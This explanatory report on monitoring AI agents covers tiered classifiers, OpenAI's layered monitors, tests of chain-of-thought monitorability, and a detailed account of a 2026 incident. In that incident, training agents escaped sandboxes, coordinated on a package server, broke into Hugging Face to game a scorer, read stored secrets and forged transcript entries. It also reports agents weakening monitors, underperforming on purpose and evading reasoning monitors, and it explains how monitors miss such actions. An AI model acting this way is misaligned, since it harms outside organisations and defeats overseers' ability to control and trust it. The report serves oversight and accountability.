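Suppose the first-stage check adds 0.5% overhead, the second-stage check adds 23% to the activity it examines, and 2% of activity reaches the second stage. The total overhead is then 0.5% + 0.02 × 23%, or just under 1%.

According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic achieved a reduction of this size with its "constitutional classifiers", programs that check a model's output for violations of the company's policies. Anthropic cut the overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a fuller analysis on the small share that the light check flagged.

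The result may not carry over to agents, because those classifiers screen content rather than actions. Li and Zhao's argument about authority implies that a check that uses little compute may not reveal whether the user authorised a tool call. If it doesn't, more activity has to go to the check that uses more compute, and *p* rises. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring the company's own agents and training runs adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored models, even though that system also has several stages. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies a lot between workloads.

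Tiering has another weakness, since a harmful action that passes the first check never reaches the better one. One remedy is to send a random sample of the passed actions to the better check as well. At a 5% sampling rate, which OpenAI uses for some of its traffic, a missed action has a one in twenty chance of a second look. But if the same kind of misbehaviour gets past the first check in 45 separate cases, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 90% (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). Sampling is therefore useful for discovering what the first check overlooks, but it is unlikely to prevent a particular leak.

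Srikumar and Nguyen would also cut logging costs by sampling, as network engineers do when they record one data packet in a thousand. A sample that size would show a company how busy its agents are, but it would miss all 100 of the imagined company's daily harmful calls on nine days out of ten. It also wouldn't give an auditor the complete record of a single run. Srikumar and Nguyen want heavier monitoring where the stakes are high, so a sensible version of their advice would be to keep full records for agents that can do serious damage and samples for the rest.

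### How much detection a deployment needs

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* offers a way to make that choice. The report comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, and its contributors include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the report, the need for real-time detection depends on three factors, one of which is the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design enables it to do.

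| Factor | Examples that call for more detection | Examples that call for less |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handling personal or financial data, work that affects someone's health, changes to critical code | Scheduling, summaries, text for a website |
| Reversibility | Payments, deleting or overwriting data, sending messages | Work in a test environment |
| Affordances | Free choice and combination of tools, memory that lasts across sessions | Fixed tools and workflows |

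By these criteria, the email agent needs fairly strong detection, because it handles personal data and nobody can recall a sent message. It has few tools, so the company can focus on checking emails as they are sent instead of paying for a model to review every database query. An agent that summarises meetings would need much less detection, unless someone later lets it email the summaries to clients.

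Partnership on AI doesn't attach weights or thresholds to the factors, so two companies could apply them honestly and reach different conclusions. The classification can also go out of date. Arora describes agents that gradually gain access to more tools without anyone reassessing whether the original task justifies it. A deployer that sets the level of monitoring only at launch may not notice when a low-risk agent becomes high-risk.

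### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI has combined many of these methods to monitor the agents its staff use and the models it trains. It did so partly because of the long-running model that published its results on GitHub. That model also tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model then got past the scanner through steps that each looked acceptable.

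Repeated attempts are a general problem for gates that check one call at a time. Suppose a gate misses 17% of harmful calls and an agent makes five attempts at the same forbidden result. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would get past the gate would be 61% (1 − 0.83⁵). Arora thinks a monitor should treat a new attempt after a refusal as a warning in its own right, which a gate with no memory of earlier calls can't do.

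OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is getting round a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

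This is encouraging but hard to assess, because OpenAI published neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. Some of the severity ratings may also partly reflect luck. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. In another, it tried and failed to get into other employees' computing environments. OpenAI designed the first version to be cautious and has since been trying to reduce needless interruptions. It reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after restoring access.

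After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the four layers of the system as of October 2026:

- Layer 0 consists of small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms, and they pass on a random 5% of what they don't flag.
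- In Layer 1, a model reviews the agent's recent conversation, its tool calls and its written reasoning for signs of deception, unauthorised action or attempts to manipulate a test.
- In Layer 2, an investigating agent examines the flagged cases. It can go through the earlier transcripts, check what an evaluation was for and run code in an isolated environment.
- Layer 3, for sensitive work, compares the transcripts with network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation before it alerts a person.

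Work that staff do with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips Layer 0 and goes straight to the model reviewer. The reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up context. A long turn could therefore go unreviewed for some time, and OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes.

In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting something worrying. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the work. This is a sensible default because the work does not continue while staff are still unsure. By October, high-priority alerts typically reached staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones paused the work automatically.

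OpenAI can point to one real incident that its monitors caught. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the July incident through the new system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had strengthened the monitors because of that incident, so the replay is a weaker test than a new kind of failure would be. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the system, adds that nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay.

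Fifteen minutes is quick enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes more than a day, but would be far too slow for the email agent, which might finish its task in under a minute. For short, irreversible actions, the company needs a gate or a fixed restriction. Slower monitoring mainly helps it notice recurring mistakes.

### What the monitor never sees

Detection rates describe only the activity that a monitor examines. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has listed several ways a monitor that checks single actions can fail, according to The Indian Express. A harmful action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, it may never reach the monitor, the monitor may miss it, or a human reviewer may wrongly clear it.

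These losses compound. If 90% of harmful actions reach the monitor, the monitor flags 83% of those, and reviewers recognise 95% of the correct flags, the company stops about 71% of harmful actions (0.90 × 0.83 × 0.95). Improving the monitor alone could raise that to at most about 86%, and going higher would require better coverage or reviewing.

OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on its staff's use of its most advanced models and on its main training runs, and did not cover every run that used tools. According to Diario TI, the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the internal cybersecurity evaluation where the July incident began. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that METR, in an outside review in October 2026, estimated that 75% to 94% of one class of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, and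 found weaknesses that OpenAI says it has fixed. A week later, OpenAI said its monitoring covered all internal Codex traffic, and every training run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Searching for missed actions afterwards is expensive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is using AI to go through 50 petabytes of data to establish what its agents did in recent incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Earlier monitoring might not have been cheaper, since the company would have had to pay for it even on days when nothing went wrong. But late discovery also means that those harmed find out later.

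OpenAI provides a more limited version of its monitoring for some outside uses of its most capable models. Where the product supports it, a monitor can pause a conversation and give the user the information to review. NDTV Profit notes that OpenAI's human reviewers do not routinely receive these alerts, partly for privacy reasons. A business customer can have the alerts sent to its own security team, but it then needs people with the time to read them and the authority to stop the agent.

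## Is it enough to watch actions, or must the agent's reasoning be read too?

OpenAI's internal monitors read an agent's tool calls and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, while Aegis monitors only the tool calls. Whether the reasoning is worth reading depends on what someone needs to learn, because the same action can have quite different causes.

Suppose the log shows that the email agent sent a customer's full record to the wrong person. The agent may have confused two addresses, followed an instruction hidden in the outside service's reply, or knowingly broken the company's rule. The first calls for a better address lookup, the second for a filter on outside text, and the third perhaps for another model.

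A deployer might rely on actions because an agent does harm through them and the deployer can record them itself. OpenAI found that a monitor could flag many severe kinds of misbehaviour from the actions alone. Subtler cases are harder to judge this way. If an agent does poor work on a safety test, for example, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose.

An agent's reasoning can also show that it was aware of a limit it broke. In a subset of AISI's simulated hacking runs that were especially likely to provoke a violation, Astra mentioned the task's limits in its reasoning every time, yet often went on to attack outside targets. Someone who saw only its actions might have concluded that it had overlooked the limits. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that a lack of reasoning transcripts would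 have greatly hindered the work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026), a Spanish-language news report.

But reading an agent's reasoning doesn't always explain its actions. *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, in The Straits Times, reports that two coding agents weakened parts of OpenAI's monitoring system in October 2026. OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken them, but it still had no "satisfying explanation".

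### Measuring what the reasoning adds

The discovery in March 2025 that reasoning models had cheated led to recommendations that developers preserve their ability to monitor the chain of thought (Blockchain News, 2026). That December, OpenAI published tests to measure this ability, which researchers call monitorability (Guan et al., 2025). The company still uses the tests in its system cards.

In each test, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers run the monitor on the reasoning alone, on the actions and outputs alone, and on everything together. They compare its answers with the truth, which they know from the design of the test or from a separate grader.

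Some questions for the monitor are about influence, such as whether a hint the researchers added to the task changed the model's answer. Others are about method, such as which theorem the model used to solve a problem. A third group is about the result, such as whether a coding agent cheated to pass its tests.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. A monitor that sees only actions catches 50 of the cheating runs and clears 90 of the honest ones, so it scores 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. When it also sees the reasoning, it catches 80 and clears 95, so it scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, an increase of 0.31. A monitor that flagged every run would score zero, because it would clear no honest ones.

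In both the 2025 tests and OpenAI's tests of Astra, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to actions. OpenAI plots the gap against the length of the reasoning rather than giving a single figure. The gap also depends on the questions. It is often hard to tell from actions alone whether a hint influenced an answer, so a test suite that asks this often will show a larger gap.

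### The decline in 2026

Reasoning still helps a monitor, but a monitor can learn less from Astra's than from that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's comparison of the two models came out as follows:

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrows when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
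| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row occurs because Astra's reasoning is shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. Deployers who lower a model's reasoning effort may save money but have less reasoning to read. At medium effort, Astra scored below Sol in almost every test of this kind.

In a few tests, even long reasoning failed to show what had influenced the model's answers. In one, a patient's opinion shifted the model's answers to health questions, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Someone who read only that reasoning would have got the cause wrong.

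Astra's better score on actions is only partly reassuring. In some tests, its final answers were more open about what had influenced them. In another, OpenAI attributes the higher score to Astra being worse at hiding a violation, though no less inclined to try. Some of the remaining gains came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

OpenAI also tested how well the models could evade monitoring when instructed to. In a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, it told both models to underperform without being caught. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors, but less than 11% of Astra's. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitoring, which had the full record, caught almost none from either model. A deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake, so watching the actions couldn't make up for uninformative reasoning.

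Sabotage was easier to detect. When the models had to do a forbidden task during ordinary coding work, monitors that could see the actions did much better than a monitor that read only the reasoning. A specialised monitor with the full record missed very little. OpenAI's production system did less well, and sometimes failed to give an incident the top priority that alerts the security team.

These results mostly show what models can do, but one test gives some evidence about what they are inclined to do. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also mentioned the monitor to Astra, without asking it to hide anything, the same monitor caught substantially fewer successful attacks. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions still caught them all.

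OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text when a task requires that reasoning. Researchers gave it secret maths problems that it had to work through in writing, and a monitor with access to the full record always detected this work. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that a model can do without writing anything down.

However, that range of tasks is growing. AISI estimated how long a competition maths problem can take a human before a model that writes no reasoning fails half the time. The figure was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. AISI also did not test whether Astra successfully evades monitors.

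Researchers also watch for controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. The test suite CoT-Control gives a model an ordinary problem along with an instruction such as "reason only in lowercase letters". Failure is the better result, because a model that can't follow such an instruction probably can't disguise its reasoning either. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Blockchain News reports that in March 2026, prompts that taught a model to follow one type of instruction did not help it with new types. Six months later, Astra did better than its predecessors on all eight types in the suite.

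The trend continued in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors of its reasoning more successfully than GPT-6 Astra had. The quoted sentence omits the number of tests and the size of the change. Mowshowitz adds that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

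*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely be unable to do the job developers now give it. The GPT-6.2 result fits that forecast, but two declines in a row are weak evidence for its timing. They are still a good reason not to build an audit process that depends on reasoning staying as informative as it is now.

### Why good practice may not preserve it

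The main precaution is to keep the chain of thought away from the graders that score a model during training. If a grader reads the reasoning and deducts points whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The grader rewards both equally, so training may produce a model that cheats just as often and leaves less evidence.

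OpenAI has committed to avoiding direct training pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models, according to Blockchain News. The company is "fairly confident" that there was no significant pressure of this kind on Astra, yet the model's control over its reasoning grew during training. If OpenAI is right, avoiding such pressure was not enough to prevent that growth.

OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but has found that controllability rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning. A model that can do more work internally needs to write down fewer steps, even if no grader penalises it for writing them. Indirect pressure from training is another possible cause, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer. If training rewards brief, confident answers, the reasoning could become briefer and more confident too.

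A model's architecture could also reduce how much of its reasoning it writes out. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) discusses Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next token. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain the rise in controllability, though that statement doesn't cover the shorter reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other developers might extend the technique until no one could read their models' reasoning at all.

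Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, wants an industry-wide standard for monitorability. The case for one is strong if keeping a model's reasoning readable makes the model slower or less capable, because a developer that accepts this tradeoff alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI has said it will not accept a decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned. But it does not specify the limit in its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it.

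A standard would also need tests that a model can't manipulate. In one of its monitorability tests, OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable, and the monitor caught less of the model's cheating. A model with a reason to look more or less transparent than it is could distort the results.

### Who can read the reasoning

The company that has to explain the leaked email may not have the agent's reasoning, even if that reasoning is informative. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the raw chain of thought as protected. Users normally see the final response, the agent's interactions with tools and a summary of the reasoning.

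OpenAI protects its models' raw reasoning because a rival could use it to train a model with similar abilities and none of the safeguards. The reasoning is especially useful for this because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which is also why an auditor would want it. In an internal test, attackers recovered protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards.

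A summary of an agent's reasoning is a poor substitute for the full text, because it may leave out the phrase that would have explained an action, and a deployer can't check it against the original. Summaries may also be missing, as up to 80% were in AISI's long simulated hacking runs, according to OpenAI. AISI had intended to use the summaries to monitor the agent, and warned that the same gaps in ordinary deployments could undermine this kind of monitoring.

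Professional testers face similar limits. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, could see Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing. It could not see Sol's reasoning, so it compared how often Astra and the older GPT-5.5 recognised that they were being tested.

OpenAI's own monitor reads the raw reasoning when outside customers use Astra with tools. The developer may therefore be able to explain an incident that the deployer cannot. Before buying, a deployer can ask whether the developer will preserve the raw reasoning after a complaint, for how long, and who may examine it. The deployer should also log every summary it receives and record when one is missing.

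A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can save the model's full reasoning, but it then has to store and protect those records. Reasoning may also be hard to follow. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear.

### What each record can support in an audit

For the leaked email, the records would support different conclusions:

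| Record | What an auditor could conclude | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, outputs and approvals | Which details the agent sent, to whom, and whether anyone approved the message | Why the agent included those details |
| Raw reasoning | That the agent had noticed the approval rule, or was acting on text from the outside service, if it wrote as much | Whether something it did not mention also influenced it |
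| Summary of the reasoning | Which steps deserve a closer look | What the agent wrote, and what the summary left out |

If the agent's reasoning contains a plan to avoid the approval rule, and the log shows that it carried out the plan, an auditor has strong evidence that the breach was deliberate. Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence of innocence, particularly when it is short. The company should therefore word its rules so that the action log alone can establish a violation, and use the reasoning mainly to find the cause and choose a remedy.

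## What records and alarms did in the agent incidents of 2026

Monitoring can fail at several points, and all of the following failures happened in 2026, mostly with agents in training or testing rather than agents serving customers. The system may not record a harmful action, or it may record the action without anyone reading the record. Staff may see a warning and let the work continue. A company may know about harm and be slow to tell the people affected.

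The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented case because OpenAI and METR each published a long report about it on 26 August.

### The Hugging Face incident by date

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. The agents could still install software from a package server inside the company. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that got stuck on a task began leaving one another messages on that server, and some found ways to reach the internet.

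| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with a task it cannot complete offline tries to reach the internet, fails, and leaves a file on the package server |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
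| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic makes the server fail. A second alert leads OpenAI to open a security incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation |
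| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI's narrative starts on 8 May, but its detailed list of events goes back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to the server. One stray file would have been hard to recognise as a warning. The attempt to leave the sandbox was a clearer sign, and from 12 May the messages were on a server OpenAI ran. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

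### Warnings that did not stop the work

The alert on 27 June concerned agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a software weakness and retrieve a secret code called a flag. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. Even so, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

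The technical report gives no reason for this advice. One plausible explanation is that agents are meant to hack in ExploitGym, so a network scan could look like part of the task. To tell whether it was, staff would have needed a clear rule about which systems the agents could touch and what to do when an agent went beyond them.

Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face started after 7 July, on a rebuilt server. The sighting in late May may have been the more serious missed opportunity. The research model behind the later attack was in training while agents had access to the message board and the internet, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them. If the team that saw the messages had alerted more people, OpenAI might have corrected the training before the habit of probing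 grew stronger.

On 5 July, staff responded much more forcefully, taking the server offline, revoking the agents' credentials, blocking the weakness the agents had used and reporting it to the server's maker. These steps addressed the security fault but not the agents' reasons for exploiting it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Another team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had described it eight days earlier, but the people deciding whether to resume the evaluations did not have this information.

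No OpenAI alarm is known to have interrupted the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Four days later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, after agents had turned to OpenAI's internal systems. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Early the next day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

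Response time also mattered in a smaller incident at Meta in March, when an internal agent exposed data for two hours. Even a team that met the alert and response targets OpenAI set in August could leave data exposed for an hour.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, stresses that employees made many safety decisions, including how to supervise an untested model and what to do when they found agents coordinating. The timeline supports this. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. A better detector would have helped little on 27 June, because the existing one worked and staff correctly identified the source of the activity.

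### Records that nobody was reading

All three alerts came from tools that watch networks, servers and accounts. OpenAI also had transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which contained much more direct evidence. One agent wrote during the attack that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", then considered the benefit to its task. But the monitors that would have checked this reasoning did not cover the evaluation.

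The transcripts also show that the agents most in need of watching were those working on tasks no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. There were 198 such tasks among ExploitGym's 898 (22%), and some are probably impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)).

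Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. A monitor with a limited budget could have used both facts by looking more closely at agents that had spent a long time on a task nobody had solved. This check requires only the task's history and the length of the run.

The agents ran without several safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers: the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity, the production system prompt, and auto-review, a gate that uses a second model to check risky tool calls.

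After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model had the production scaffold and system prompt. OpenAI also ran auto-review on a set of transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

These results support the view that a model's surroundings strongly affect how safely it acts, and they give reason not to assume that a customer's agent would have behaved as the test agents did. However, OpenAI designed the tests after it knew what had gone wrong, and it doesn't say how many runs it did. The organisations the agents attacked had no say in which safeguards were on.

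### What METR examined

On 29 July, in an update to its statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits.

They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts METR read dated from 7 July or later.

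METR's report did not cover the earlier behaviour in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or how OpenAI investigated and responded to the incident. It is strong evidence about the agents, but it does not assess whether staff acted reasonably on 27 June. The public has to judge that mostly from OpenAI's own account.

METR's two main sets of records were more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, and a person would need about 50 hours to read one million, so the investigators could read only a small part of the records themselves.

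Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, searching the records and picking out passages for people to check. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits for running the model, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although METR used some of the credits to analyse the messages.

The investigators acknowledge weaknesses in this method. Their agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that took time to notice and often accepted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the incident had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that it deliberately gave a misleading picture. METR found no instance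 of this but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

### Who took part, and why

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most did neither. But among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and about 5% on Sol.

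The agents' motive is harder to work out from their actions. According to METR, many of them already had the answers to their test, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Because the site held material related to the test, the break-in looks like an attempt to steal the answers.

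The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks.

OpenAI's technical report emphasizes agents looking for solutions online, while its blog post also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. The two explanations are compatible, since different agents had different aims at different times, but they suggest different remedies. Hiding the answers more carefully would have done little about agents that already had them. OpenAI could have reduced the preoccupation with the scorer by telling agents how it scored the test, or by giving them an accepted way to report that a task was impossible. Neither measure would deal with an agent that knowingly continues to exceed its authority.

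### Missing and false entries

METR checked its two sets of records against each other to estimate how much was missing. It took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages and a bit more than 90% of the activity on the board.

Much of the missing activity was lost in container resets, which returned an agent's working environment to an earlier state and removed the most recent part of its transcript. Agents had also exchanged some files through outside services that METR's main records did not cover. The gaps were probably too small to affect the broad conclusions, but a gap of a few minutes could matter a great deal to an auditor trying to explain one leaked file.

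The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct them within the available time and computing budget. METR estimated the times by another method and checked the method against 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. Anyone comparing an agent's transcript with a victim's server log would need those times, and an ordinary logging system could have stored them with almost no overhead.

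To fool the scorer, some agents developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case it found was a small and obvious test, and the steps the agent took to set up the deception remained visible.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors read a different copy of the record than the one METR received as transcripts. Hash chains and signatures would not have caught these entries, because they were false when they were written. An independent record made by software that the agent could not reach would have been more useful.

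### Searching 50 petabytes of past activity

After the break-in, OpenAI began looking for other cases in which its agents had gone too far. On 29 July, Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had found four accounts on four outside services that agents had used during the incident, but no other case as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents, which had been in training or testing (Zahn, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*).

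CNA reported on 1 October that the break-in at Hugging Face was still the most severe case OpenAI had found in its search of about 50 petabytes of data. At the reported cost of $500,000 a day, three months of searching would cost about $45 million. The scale of the search shows how much activity OpenAI had recorded without examining closely. Without those records, however, OpenAI could not have identified so many of the affected organisations.

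OpenAI expected the review to take months and does not appear to have published overall results by December 2026. The number of notifications is a poor substitute for those results because it covers both organisations whose systems an agent entered and those whose public pages an agent used in unintended ways, and OpenAI has not given a breakdown.

Another count of incidents comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". According to Inc. Russia, the state alleges that most of these were not previously public and that some involved employees' personal data.

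No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the suit singles out one company for a problem that all large developers face. The figures of 80 incidents and 100 notifications are consistent, because one incident can affect several organisations. The lawsuit may eventually produce more detail than the notifications have, if the court makes the underlying records public.

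### When the affected organisations heard

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it found the connection. Notification went less smoothly in Australia, where OpenAI agents entered public health websites in June and gained access to public and non-public files. Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting, gives Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's timeline. OpenAI emailed a publicly listed address on 10 September, and the message took another five days to reach the government's cybersecurity department.

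At least ten weeks therefore passed between the access and the email. How much of the delay was slow reporting depends on when OpenAI's staff found the activity. If they found it in early September, the main failure was that nobody had examined the June records. If they had known for weeks, they withheld information that the government could have used to check its systems.

The last five days are easier to explain, because OpenAI apparently had no direct contact who would recognise the message as urgent. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded better. A developer whose agents use the internet can prepare by keeping a list of national cybersecurity agencies and deciding in advance who will call them.

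Late notice also affects what evidence remains. An organisation that keeps server logs for 60 days would have lost its records of June activity by the time the email arrived, and would have to rely on OpenAI to tell it which files the agents had opened.

### What outsiders found for themselves

Hugging Face noticed the attack, cut off the agents and announced the incident before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. By comparing Hugging Face's records with OpenAI's findings, the companies convincingly linked OpenAI's agents to the attack.

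Smaller organisations may notice agents without being able to stop them. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) describes a small German wiki where OpenAI agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months, or roughly 160 to 200 a day. The site's moderator, who had no control over the agents, tried to remove the posts, and the agents worked to keep them up.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that Transluce, an outside research group looking for wider patterns, found agents testing data providers' sites for weaknesses during routine tasks.

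The digital forensics company Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours searching public sources, including web archives and reports from a website-scanning service. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes activity between March and September that appears to have begun with requests for health, trade and university statistics. The investigators did not have the targets' server logs, which would have shown more reliably what each site sent back.

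The company counted 55 websites, a figure that many news reports repeated. It does not mean 55 successful break-ins. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, notes that most of the data the agents collected was public, and the evidence varied between sites:

| Target | What public records show | What Asymmetric could establish |
|---|---|---|
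| Climate Reanalyzer, a climate data site | Requests for configuration files and a backup of the site's code | No evidence that the requests succeeded |
| US Department of Education's civil rights data | Requests that might have made a database return extra records | Attempts only, with no confirmed success |
| A test version of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site | Requests that returned data | The data was public, as far as the investigators knew |

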